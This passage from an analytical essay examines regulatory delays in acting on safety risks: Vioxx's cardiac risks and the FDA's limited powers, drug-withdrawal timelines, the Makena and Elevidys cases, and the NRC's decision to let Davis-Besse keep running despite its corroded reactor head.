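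The trial also gave the FDA a reason not to act hastily. For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, Vioxx prevented about 24 ulcers, bleeds and similar events, eight of them severe, but was associated with about six more heart attacks. If naproxen explained even part of the difference in heart attacks, many patients might still have been better off with Vioxx.

### What Merck held and who saw it

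Merck finished the VIGOR trial of Vioxx in March 2000 and gave the FDA the results in June. The journal article on the trial left out three of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group. A subpoena in a lawsuit over the drug later produced a memo dated 5 July 2000. The journal's editors concluded from the memo that at least two of the article's authors had known of the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005, *Expression of Concern*). The editors also found that someone had deleted other data on heart risks from the manuscript two days before it was submitted.

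According to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, Merck replied that the three heart attacks had occurred after a cut-off date set in advance. Leaving them out changed the overall result little, reducing the ratio between the groups from 5 to 4.25. It mattered more for deciding who was at risk, because none of the three patients had a history of heart disease or stroke that called for aspirin. The article had reported no significant difference among such patients, which suggested that the danger was confined to the 4% of participants who should have been taking aspirin. Among the rest, the article's data showed nine heart attacks against four, and the full data showed 12 against four. Even the full count could have been chance, but it made the article's reassurance about these patients much weaker.

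The FDA published the full count in February 2001. The journal's editors saw it that year but assumed the authors had learned of the extra cases too late to include them. James Wright, an expert witness for law firms in the Vioxx litigation, told CMAJ that the journal should have reacted then.

The FDA had the crucial figures on Vioxx, whereas the FAA never received the simulator result that would have undermined its assumptions about pilots. The information gap was mainly between Merck and the FDA on one side and doctors and patients on the other, and Merck's marketing widened it. In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter about a promotional campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings", according to CBS News.

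### Fourteen months of negotiation

An FDA advisory panel reviewed VIGOR in February 2001 and recommended more studies, but not a withdrawal. The FDA and Merck discussed a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart. Merck raised ethical and logistical objections and offered to monitor heart problems in APPROVe, a trial it was already running. The label did not change until 11 April 2002, 14 months after the panel met and 22 months after the FDA had received the VIGOR results.

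The FDA blamed the delay on its limited powers. It could reject wording that Merck proposed, but it could not order Merck to add a warning. If a company refused, the FDA's main options were to go to court or to begin proceedings, including a formal hearing, to withdraw the drug's approval. "We have to negotiate with the company," Kweder told a Senate committee, in testimony that Gilhooley quotes. The FDA's power to order a heart trial was disputed. The cardiologist Eric Topol argued that the agency had this authority and never used it.

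The FDA had leverage because Merck wanted to claim the stomach benefit on the label, and the agency approved that claim in the same label change. The new label advised caution in patients with a history of heart disease, described the significance of the heart findings as "unknown" and recommended against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. But the FDA put the heart risk under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings". The next day Merck suggested to reporters that data from two placebo trials, also on the label, tempered the precaution, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Vioxx CV Precaution Mitigated By Data Showing Similar Placebo CV Risk* (2002).

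David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, thought the FDA should have banned the high dose of Vioxx. He testified that the label change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed that dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck ran APPROVe to find out whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps, growths that can become cancerous. The trial enrolled 2,586 people who had already had such growths and assigned them to 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo for three years. This was an ordinary dose, and with a placebo group nobody could attribute a difference to naproxen. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported these results:

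| | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a confirmed clotting event, such as a heart attack or stroke | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| In the first 18 months | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| After 18 months | 1.71 | 0.38 |
| Patients with heart attacks | 21 | 9 |

An outside safety board recommended stopping the trial about two months early. Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September 2004, told officials the next day that it would withdraw the drug, and did so on 30 September. News On 6 reported that Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, testified that the company had acted within four days of learning the results. The trigger interval was therefore four days, and the warning interval was four and a half years if counted from the end of VIGOR.

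Kweder credited the discovery to the FDA's vigilance in requiring long-term trials. The FDA did require Merck to monitor heart risks in its trials and submit the data. But APPROVe began enrolling patients in February 2000, before the FDA had seen the VIGOR results, and it was started for an unrelated purpose.

APPROVe was weak evidence that most short-term Vioxx users had been safe, although Merck stressed that the trial showed no excess risk in the first 18 months of use. The investigators divided the trial at 18 months only after seeing the data, and the later gap between the groups came mostly from a fall in the placebo group's rate, not a rise in the Vioxx group's. Jüni and colleagues found similar risks in short and long trials. Patient Care reported that a review of 23 observational studies by McGettigan and Henry also found that the risk appeared early.

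### When the evidence became clear

Five weeks after the withdrawal, Jüni and colleagues published a *cumulative meta-analysis* in the Lancet. This method adds trials in the order their results became available and recalculates the combined result after each one. They included 18 randomized trials, all sponsored by Merck, that compared Vioxx with a placebo or another painkiller in people with arthritis or back pain. They dated each trial by when its data first reached the FDA, a major conference or a journal, so the analysis approximates what someone with access to the FDA's files could have known at the time.

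| Evidence included | Patients | Heart attacks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials before VIGOR | 5,193 | 16 | 0.855 |
| VIGOR added | 13,269 | 40 | 0.070 |
| Next trial added | 14,247 | 44 | 0.034 |
| End of 2000 | 20,742 | 52 | 0.010 |
| October 2001 | 21,432 | 64 | 0.007 |

By the end of 2000, the evidence showed that patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.22 to 4.33. The result had become statistically significant during that year by the usual standard, a p-value below 0.05, which means that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if Vioxx had no effect. Merck withdrew the drug three years and nine months after the end of 2000. Jüni and colleagues concluded that it should have done so several years earlier.

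The main weakness of this conclusion is that it depends heavily on VIGOR, and therefore on the dispute over naproxen. The risk was 2.93 times as high with Vioxx as with naproxen, but only 1.04 times as high as with a placebo. Bresalier and colleagues pointed out that earlier trials, taken together, had shown no increased risk compared with a placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. One pooled analysis had covered more than 28,000 patients. A cumulative analysis also tests the same question repeatedly, which makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance.

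Jüni and colleagues answered some of these objections. They argued that the placebo comparison included too few heart attacks to rule out a threefold risk, and that the variation between comparison drugs could have been due to chance. They also argued that Merck's pooled analyses had diluted the effect by combining heart attacks with other outcomes, such as strokes, for which their own analysis found no increase.

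Ross and colleagues later avoided the naproxen problem by pooling only placebo-controlled trials, 30 of them with 20,152 participants, according to HCPLive. In the trials completed by December 2000, the rate of clotting events or death was 2.18 times as high with Vioxx as with placebo. This ratio fell to 1.35 by June 2001, then rose to 1.39 by April 2002 and 1.43 by September 2004, HealthDay reported. The sharp drop suggests that the first estimate rested on few events, but every estimate showed a higher rate with Vioxx.

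By the end of 2000, the evidence justified a prominent warning and a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart. The case for ending sales was weaker because the clearest evidence came from comparing a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen.

### Graham's estimate of the damage

Graham and the health provider Kaiser Permanente studied the records of 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 who took Vioxx and 40,405 who took Celebrex, a rival COX-2 drug, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Compared with Celebrex, high-dose Vioxx multiplied the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death by 3.7, and lower doses multiplied it by 1.5. Graham combined these risks with national figures for 92.8 million prescriptions. PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004) reported his resulting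 estimate that Vioxx had caused 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States from 1999 to 2003.

He considered this figure very conservative. He told the Senate that the risks found in VIGOR and APPROVe gave an estimate of 88,000 to 139,000 people instead, and that 30 to 40% of them had probably died.

Kweder objected that researchers using health records have difficulty separating a drug's effect from smoking, high blood pressure and other causes of heart disease. FDA scientists had also questioned the study's design and statistical modelling. Graham's higher range has a different problem because it relies on VIGOR, which tested a dose that the FDA had not approved for long-term use. His estimate of deaths is the least certain of his figures. Ten patients died in each group of APPROVe, and the two groups in VIGOR had the same rate of death from heart disease and stroke,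 though neither trial was large enough to rule out an increase in deaths.

Other evidence suggests that the lower estimate was too low. A separate trial found that Celebrex also raised the risk of heart problems, so comparing the two drugs would make Vioxx look safer than it was. Ordinary patients were also in worse health than trial participants. Jüni and colleagues calculated that Vioxx would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 people like those in the trials, but one for every 70 like those in Tennessee's Medicaid program, many of whom already had heart disease. If each of the 92.8 million prescriptions lasted a month, those rates imply between 14,000 and 110,000 extra heart attacks. The true number was probably in the tens of thousands, but nobody can identify the people affected.

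Graham also blamed the FDA's structure. The office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it, while his own office could only try to persuade the approving office. He said that managers had pressured him to change his conclusions about high-dose Vioxx, and that one called his study "a scientific rumor" eight days before the withdrawal. Kweder said Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily after colleagues raised scientific concerns.

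He also argued that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. This demanding standard cannot fully explain the FDA's inaction, because the pooled trials had met the usual statistical standard by the end of 2000. The agency was also not continuously combining the evidence it already had.

### The powers Congress added in 2007

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes when new safety information emerges. A company has 30 days to propose a change or explain why none is needed. Discussions normally end within another 30 days, and the FDA then has 15 days to issue an order. The FDA can move faster to protect public health. It can also require a company to run a new trial after approval if there are signs of a serious risk and less burdensome methods would not be enough. Gilhooley notes that the law lets the FDA design its own procedures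 for resolving disputes instead of holding formal hearings.

With these powers, the FDA could have cut the 14 months of negotiation to about three and ordered a heart trial in 2001. It would still have had to decide that the danger justified using them. According to Graham, FDA managers saw no outstanding safety problem with Vioxx six weeks before Merck withdrew it, and that August the agency approved the drug for children with rheumatoid arthritis.

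The government could also have suspended the approval, as it had with phenformin. Graham's lower estimate comes to about 500 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths a month, compared with an estimated 4 to 60 deaths a month from phenformin. But the phenformin estimate was available before the government acted, while Graham did not finish his main analysis until August 2004, the month before Vioxx left the market.

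## How long drug withdrawals take

In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) measured the time from the first report of a side effect to the first withdrawal of the medicine in any country. The median was six years overall and three years for medicines launched after 1960. Vioxx was fairly typical, leaving the market four and a half years after the end of the trial that first linked it strongly to heart attacks.

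### The record since 1953

The researchers started with the World Health Organization's list of banned and restricted medicines, then searched regulators' websites, reference books and journal databases. They found 644 withdrawn products and excluded 75 that companies had dropped for commercial reasons, 96 herbal or over-the-counter products and 11 others, leaving 462. For each one, they looked for the earliest report of the side effect that led to its withdrawal.

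Liver damage was the most common reason (18%), followed by immune reactions (17%), nerve damage (16%) and heart damage (14%). Deaths contributed to a quarter of the withdrawals. In 71% of cases, the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. Randomized trials were the best evidence in only 6%, so Vioxx was unusual in that respect. Case reports were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn medicines launched in the 1950s but 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the later group had only 26 medicines.

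The delays varied enormously. This table gives the medians, with the range for the middle half of the medicines in parentheses:

| Interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of harm | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

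Doctors reported harm sooner for newer medicines, but regulators and companies did not clearly act on those reports faster. Among medicines launched after 1960, Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall in the time from first report to withdrawal, even though their method was biased towards finding one. A medicine launched in 2000 could enter the data only if it was withdrawn within about 14 years, so the slowest withdrawals of recent medicines are missing. However, more than 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the full set, which suggests improvement.

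Countries often disagreed about the same medicine. Only 43 of the 462 medicines left the market worldwide, while 179 left it in just one country. Excluding worldwide withdrawals, 309 left the market in at least one European country and only 63 in at least one African country. The researchers attributed this gap partly to weak monitoring, since only 4% of African countries had even moderately developed systems for tracking side effects. But they did not know where each medicine had been approved, so some of the gap may reflect drugs that African countries never allowed. Some governments kept medicines that others had withdrawn, and even listed them as essential, according to *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*.

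The six-year median may include time when regulators had too little evidence to act. A first report may describe one patient whose illness had several possible causes, and its importance may become obvious only later. The review also covers only medicines that were eventually withdrawn, so it can't show how often similar reports turned out to be false alarms, or how many harmful medicines are still on sale. A regulator that withdrew every drug at the first report would have no delay, but it would deprive patients of many good medicines. Less than 2% of the FDA's approvals from 1950 to 2011 ended in withdrawal.

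The review does not count dangerous drugs that regulators leave on the market with stronger warnings. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* describes one such drug, epoetin, which treats anemia. Thirteen years after its approval, researchers reported deaths and tumor growth among cancer patients taking it. The drug received a warning in 2008 and stayed on sale.

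*Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, a newer study of warnings to doctors and patients, reports that about a third of the alerts led to restrictions on a medicine's use, and almost half of the medicines had their official product information changed. Roughly 5 to 7% of medicines with alerts were withdrawn, usually after several earlier warnings. The study also cites a median of about one year from first report to withdrawal, much less than the figures in the larger review. This may be partly because the shorter interval begins with a report that already pointed towards withdrawal.

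Onakpoya and colleagues recommended that regulators start formal studies sooner and consider temporary suspensions or restrictions when they suspect serious harm. Temporary measures would let regulators protect patients before they had enough evidence for a permanent decision, but would also interrupt some treatments that later proved safe.

### Makena's twelve years on the market

The problem with Makena, an injectable synthetic hormone, was instead that the FDA could not confirm it worked. On 3 February 2011, the agency gave it *accelerated approval* for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. Accelerated approval allows a drug onto the market if it improves an intermediate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit exists.

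A small study first suggested that Makena reduced premature births, according to Fortune (2023), but the confirmatory trial did not verify a benefit. In 2020 the FDA's drug center proposed to withdraw the approval. The drug's maker asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, about two years after the proposal.

At the hearing, the drug center and the company, by then Covis Pharma, presented their cases to an advisory committee. The committee also heard from the public and voted. The presiding officer wrote a report for the FDA with her recommendation, and both sides had until 6 March 2023 to respond. The FDA's head, Robert Califf, and its chief scientist, Namandjé Bumpus, reviewed all this and withdrew the approval on 6 April. The FDA also withdrew approval of eight generic versions that day (FDA, 2023).

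Most of the two and a half years between the proposal and the decision passed before the hearing began. The procedure let Covis answer the drug center's case in public, and it left the decision to officials who had not proposed the withdrawal. David Graham had complained during the Vioxx affair that the FDA lacked this kind of separation. But Makena stayed on sale throughout, so its maker had little commercial reason to hurry.

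Fortune reported that Makena was the first drug with accelerated approval that the FDA formally forced off the market. Other makers had withdrawn their drugs voluntarily once the FDA made clear that it intended to order their removal. Genentech, however, fought to keep its cancer drug Avastin approved for breast cancer. That dispute took only 11 months, from the FDA's proposal in December 2010 to its decision in November 2011, and Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers.

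Covis argued that the evidence on effectiveness was mixed and the drug had a good safety record. The FDA's staff replied that the drug's risks, including blood clots and depression, were not worth taking without a confirmed benefit. Califf called it "tragic" that researchers had not found an effective treatment for preterm birth, which disproportionately affects Black women.

Covis also asked the FDA to delay the withdrawal so that current patients could finish their injections and the company could use up its stock. The FDA refused, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The government had allowed 90 days for phenformin, but that drug did lower blood sugar, so its users needed time to change treatment. If Makena did not work, its patients had little to lose by stopping immediately.

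In December 2022, after Makena's hearing, Congress shortened the procedure for withdrawing drugs with accelerated approval. It replaced the formal hearing with written notice, a meeting with the FDA commissioner or a delegate, a written appeal and a period for public comment. A company can still ask for an advisory committee if none has considered the issue. Congress also let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

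The rule about trials may save more time than the shorter procedure. Nine of Makena's twelve years on the market had passed before the FDA proposed to withdraw it, and no change to the hearing would have shortened that period. Companies will probably still have time to argue for their drugs. An article on the legal website JD Supra cited the long Makena case as evidence that even companies without early confirmatory trials would get a chance to propose solutions.

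### Elevidys and the request that Sarepta refused

Elevidys shows how quickly a treatment can stop when the regulator avoids formal proceedings. It is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles. Patients receive a single infusion of a modified virus that carries a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein they lack. By mid-2024 the FDA had granted Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not.

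In March 2025 Sarepta, the manufacturer of Elevidys, announced that a patient had died of acute liver failure. On 15 June Sarepta (2025) reported a second death from the same cause. Both patients were teenagers who could not walk, and the company stopped shipping Elevidys for such patients while experts considered whether drugs that suppress the immune system could make it safer.

Both liver-failure deaths were among patients who could not walk. Company officials said that more than 900 people had received Elevidys, including about 150 in that group, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. The group's death rate was therefore about one in 75. If every patient had faced the same risk, the chance of both deaths occurring in this group would have been about one in 36. None of the other 750 or so patients died of liver failure, but at the usual 95% confidence level, their risk could still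 have been as high as one in 250.

A third death made the FDA worry about all patients. A 51-year-old man with a different disease, limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, died of liver failure after receiving an experimental Sarepta therapy that used the same type of virus. Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025) says that the company told the FDA on 20 June that his condition was life-threatening, and on 3 July that he had died. BioPharma Dive reported that the company did not mention the death when it briefed investors on 16 July, but confirmed it two days later.

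On 18 July, the day of that confirmation, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The agency had learned of the third death 15 days earlier, so publicity may have affected the timing. Sarepta refused, saying that it had no new safety information about patients who could walk and that the third patient who died had received a different product at a different dose. It also argued that the choice should remain with patients, families and doctors.

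The FDA had only asked Sarepta to stop shipping, so the company could lawfully continue. The agency did use its binding powers that day to halt Sarepta's trials of experimental treatments for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. It could also have tried to suspend the Elevidys licence, as it did with the vaccine Ixchiq five weeks later.

Sarepta soon changed its mind. On 21 July, Sarepta (2025) announced that it would pause all US shipments from the end of the next day so that it could answer the FDA's questions while the two worked on a new label. Distribution stopped within four days of the FDA's request, and the FDA didn't have to prove its case at a hearing. A company that needs the regulator's cooperation on a label and several trials has good reason to comply.

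### The families' case for access

Many Duchenne families wanted Elevidys to remain available. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, a patient group, called the reports of a halt "profoundly upsetting" in its *ELEVIDYS Update* (2025). It promised to protect access, but also demanded transparency from Sarepta and the FDA. A pause was bad for these patients because their disease keeps getting worse. Shipments had already stopped for patients who could not walk, and a boy could lose that ability while waiting.

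How much patients stood to lose depended on how well Elevidys worked, which was uncertain. Its main trial had missed its primary goal after one year. Three-year results, not yet available in July 2025, later strengthened the case that it could slow the disease in patients who can walk, according to Clinical Trials Arena. An Elevidys infusion is also irreversible, whereas patients taking Vioxx could stop when the danger became known.

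The deaths were a strong reason to stop treating patients who could not walk. The case for a wider halt was weaker, though a short halt could be justified while the FDA investigated whether the virus itself was dangerous. Families did not know how long the halt would last, and a delay of months would have been much harder to defend.

On 28 July, the FDA recommended that shipments of Elevidys resume for patients who could walk, ten days after asking Sarepta to stop them. It had concluded that the drug did not cause the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* noted that the FDA did not explain what it had learned about the three deaths that prompted its request. The article suggested that opposition from patients had played a role, and the FDA did promise in its announcement to keep listening to them.

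The Brazilian case may explain part of the reversal. Sarepta had entered the case in the FDA's database in June, so the agency could have been worried about it when asking for the full halt. But the FDA did not mention it on 18 July. Most of the other evidence for letting these patients resume treatment was already available that day, which suggests the FDA either asked for too much at first or failed to explain its reasons.

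### The new label

On 14 November 2025 the FDA (2025) approved a new label that limited Elevidys to patients who could walk. The label added a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, about liver failure. It also advised weekly liver tests for at least three months and told patients to stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months. The change came five months after Sarepta announced the second death. By comparison, the FDA and Merck took 22 months to change the Vioxx label after the agency received the trial results.

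The FDA used its 2007 powers to demand the label changes and to require a new study. Sarepta must follow about 200 Duchenne patients for at least a year after treatment. The study should reveal more about liver injuries, but it is too small to rule out rare deaths. Even if Elevidys killed one patient in 250, a study of 200 would have a 45% chance of recording no deaths.

Sarepta's sales of Elevidys were $98.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, less than half the quarterly average for 2024. The company attributed the decline mainly to the new, more restrictive label. It is now testing Elevidys with an immune-suppressing drug in the hope of regaining approval for patients who cannot walk. Sarepta (2026) expects 12-week results from the full group in the first quarter of 2027.

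## The Davis-Besse reactor, 2001 to 2002: a shutdown order that was not issued

In November 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, but then decided not to issue it. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had offered a shutdown date seven weeks after the NRC's deadline. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through six inches of steel at the top of the reactor. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held in the cooling water, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

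### How a small leak made a large hole

In a reactor like Davis-Besse, water at about 600 °F and 150 times atmospheric pressure carries heat away from the core. Operators dissolve boric acid in the water to help control the nuclear reaction. The vessel that holds the core has a removable steel cap, called the head. At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes called nozzles passed through the head and held the rods that slow or stop the reaction.

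Engineers had known for decades that boric acid could corrode the kind of steel used in the head. They expected little harm from a small leak, because water escaping at reactor temperature usually turns to steam at once and leaves a dry white powder that does not corrode steel. According to GAO's consultants, the acid stayed wet at Davis-Besse because water from a cracked nozzle had to travel six to eight inches through a narrow gap. As some of the water evaporated, the acid in the rest became more concentrated, which slowed further evaporation. Wet acid therefore reached the steel beneath a crust of powder. Tests had shown that such acid could remove about four inches of steel a year.

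FirstEnergy later estimated the leak at 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the unexplained leakage the NRC allowed. In its reply to GAO, the NRC (2004) said a leak this small could do so much damage only because old deposits had stayed caked on the head.

In 2001 the NRC was worried about nozzles breaking rather than the reactor head corroding. A crack that runs around a nozzle can break it, and the pressure can then force the nozzle out, leaving a hole through which cooling water can escape. Cracks along a nozzle's length seldom break it, so the NRC considered them less urgent, but they were probably the main source of the leak that corroded the head. Inspectors could examine the nozzles properly only with the reactor shut down.

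### From the bulletin to the draft order

Early in 2001 workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles. On 3 August the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 American reactors of this general type. The agency asked the operators of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

FirstEnergy replied on 4 September that it would inspect during its next refueling shutdown, then planned for 30 March 2002. It argued that an extra shutdown would be expensive and might strain the region's winter electricity supply. By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 without an inspection date that the NRC accepted. Operators had already found cracks in all six other reactors from the same manufacturer.

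The NRC's Inspector General, its internal investigator, reconstructed the next two weeks in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft order requiring a shutdown by 31 December. He wrote that without the inspections, "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured". The draft reached the five commissioners on 21 November.

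On 27 November an NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's nuclear president, told him about the draft and asked what the company could do to avoid it. FirstEnergy sent a list that afternoon, offering to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees cooler, keep backup safety systems available and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling. One NRC official later called the measures "window dressing". The staff put most value on the operator, but they mistakenly thought this person would have no other duties.

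Between 12 and 16 NRC officials met on 28 November to consider the offer. They first voted on whether to accept it or issue the order, and three chose the order. For the second vote, Brian Sheron, the manager running the meeting, asked whether anyone thought the plant would be unsafe before 16 February, and nobody did. This question set a lower bar for FirstEnergy, because an official could consider an accident unlikely and still find the risk unacceptable. The three dissenters told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he dropped the order on 29 November.

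### The risk estimate

The NRC's staff had calculated how much the cracks raised the chance of damage to the core:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A nozzle breaks and cooling water escapes | 1 in 50 per year |
| Such an accident damages the core | 1 in 370 |
| Added chance of core damage | 1 in 18,500 per year |
| Added chance over the seven weeks | 1 in 200,000 |

The first figure had little support. FirstEnergy had put the chance of a broken nozzle at about 1 in 390 per year. NRC staff gave the company no credit for an earlier inspection, which raised the figure to 1 in 29, before an analyst reduced it to 1 in 50 as a "best estimate". GAO's consultants thought the result was so uncertain that its value was questionable. A staff assessment of 30 November, quoted by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, put the added risk of core damage between about 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 7,700 per year.

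GAO also objected that the estimated risk exceeded the NRC's own guideline, which was generally to reject any change that added a risk of more than 1 in 100,000 per year. The NRC answered that the plant would run uninspected for only seven weeks, so the risk should be averaged over a whole year, which made it about 1 in 185,000. Averaging is reasonable up to a point, since seven weeks of a danger is better than a year of it, but it could also excuse an extreme danger that lasted a few days. Another NRC guideline, for temporarily relaxing a plant's safety rules, had a limit of 1 in 2 million, but the agency said this guideline applied only to equipment taken out of service.

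Omitting corrosion was a more serious problem than the choice of guideline. In a 1994 memo, the NRC had recognized that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but concluded that the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. In 2001 the staff also believed that workers had cleaned the head during earlier shutdowns. Like the FAA after the first 737 MAX crash, the NRC accepted a short period of risk based on an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

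The second figure in the calculation may also have been too low, because it depended on emergency cooling. In 2003 the NRC reported defects in that system, which might not have worked properly in an accident, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen.

### What FirstEnergy had told the NRC

FirstEnergy was fairly open about the cracks. At a public meeting on 28 November, it estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking. But it misled the NRC about how well it had inspected the reactor.

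The company's case for waiting relied on inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000. It submitted photographs, but the NRC's staff found them too poor to justify an exception. Workers could see and clean the head only through five-by-seven-inch openings, because for more than a decade FirstEnergy had put off a modification that would have improved access, mainly to save money. In 2000 they left some of the boric acid behind to keep to the restart schedule, but company records described the cleaning as complete.

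According to Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate penalties, FirstEnergy later admitted that the government could prove its employees had "knowingly made false representations" to the NRC to keep the plant running past 31 December. An NRC task force concluded that the agency might have discovered the leaks and corrosion a few months sooner if it had received accurate information.

But the NRC had its own evidence. Its inspectors at the plant knew that workers had cleaned boric acid from the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, which they had seldom needed to do before. The inspectors also knew that acid kept clogging the radiation monitors and that the filters had collected rust. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-colored acid on the head. The inspector did not remember them and said he would not have thought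 them important at the time.

The officials deciding on the shutdown apparently never consulted the inspectors at the plant. FirstEnergy also missed the pattern. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company said its staff had noticed each warning sign but saw "no collective significance" in them.

### Who had to prove what

Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through cracked nozzles, and any confirmed leak would have required a shutdown. Evidence from similar reactors indicated that a leak was very likely, but nobody had seen one or could look for one without stopping the plant, a situation GAO called a "Catch-22".

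Many NRC staff told the Inspector General that they would not act without absolute proof of a violation, but the law allowed the NRC to issue an order whenever it lacked "reasonable assurance" that a plant was safe. The agency's lawyers had not objected to the draft order. The director who had sent the draft still told investigators that he lacked a regulatory basis to issue it and had wanted only to alert the commissioners.

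The NRC's chairman, writing on behalf of all the commissioners, rejected this account in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He wrote that the staff needed proof of a leak only if they based an order on a violation, and that the draft order was based on a potential hazard. He added that no senior official remembered the director expressing doubts, and that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a delay.

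The deadline weakened the staff's position. They had chosen 31 December because it gave operators five months to arrange inspections, not because the danger rose sharply on that date. When the commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be safe on 31 December but not a few days later, the staff had no good answer. GAO's consultants said that this shifted the burden of proof from FirstEnergy to the NRC. But any deadline for a slowly growing danger is somewhat arbitrary, and the stronger argument for the order was that nobody had properly inspected the nozzles.

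Some officials also feared a legal fight. But FirstEnergy's nuclear president told the Inspector General that he had offered to shut the reactor down before the deadline if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced, and that a phone call would have been enough. The director confirmed that the company had made this offer.

GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, including how good the evidence must be. The NRC refused, saying that its existing rules covered the vast majority of cases and that senior managers could judge the rest.

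### Whether the delay was a mistake

The Inspector General concluded that the decision was driven largely by a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve disagreed, saying the staff had agreed to the delay only after finding no significant safety concern. GAO found no records that could settle the matter, partly because nobody had taken minutes of the crucial meeting. The NRC did not send FirstEnergy its written reasons until December 2002, a year late, and the commissioners accepted criticism on that point.

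There were also practical reasons to wait. One NRC engineer believed the country had only two sets of the necessary inspection equipment, so the plant might have sat idle for weeks before anyone could examine it.

Meserve called criticism based on the later discovery of the hole "Monday-morning quarterbacking". The staff had been right about the cracks. Inspectors found 24 in five nozzles, and the only one running around a nozzle did not go all the way through. The delay did not create the hole, which had been growing for at least four years. GAO did not necessarily question the decision, given what the NRC knew, but it found the process behind it unreliable.

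If cracks had been the only danger, seven more weeks of operation would have been defensible. The mistake was to treat the risk from cracks as the whole risk of running an uninspected reactor, because inspections also find problems that nobody has predicted.

The reactor head may have been close to failing. In 2004 the NRC estimated that it could have lasted another 2 to 13 months if the reactor had kept running after February. On the shortest estimate, shutting down on the March date that FirstEnergy originally wanted would have left about two weeks to spare. GAO's consultants cited two laboratory tests in which a head with a similar cavity burst at 2,000 and 2,700 pounds per square inch. Davis-Besse operated at 2,185.

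### Two years offline

Davis-Besse stayed shut from 16 February 2002 until March 2004, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. After the discovery, the NRC told the company that it could not restart the plant without permission. FirstEnergy replaced the reactor head and the plant's managers, and had to show that its staff now put safety first. In a company survey in November 2003, about 17% of workers still thought that management cared more about cost and schedule than about safety. The NRC approved the restart on conditions that included yearly assessments of the plant's safety culture by outsiders for five years.

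In February 2003, Congressman Dennis Kucinich petitioned the NRC to revoke FirstEnergy's licence, but the company kept it. The agency's response, *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, came from the office then headed by Sheron, who had run the 2001 vote.

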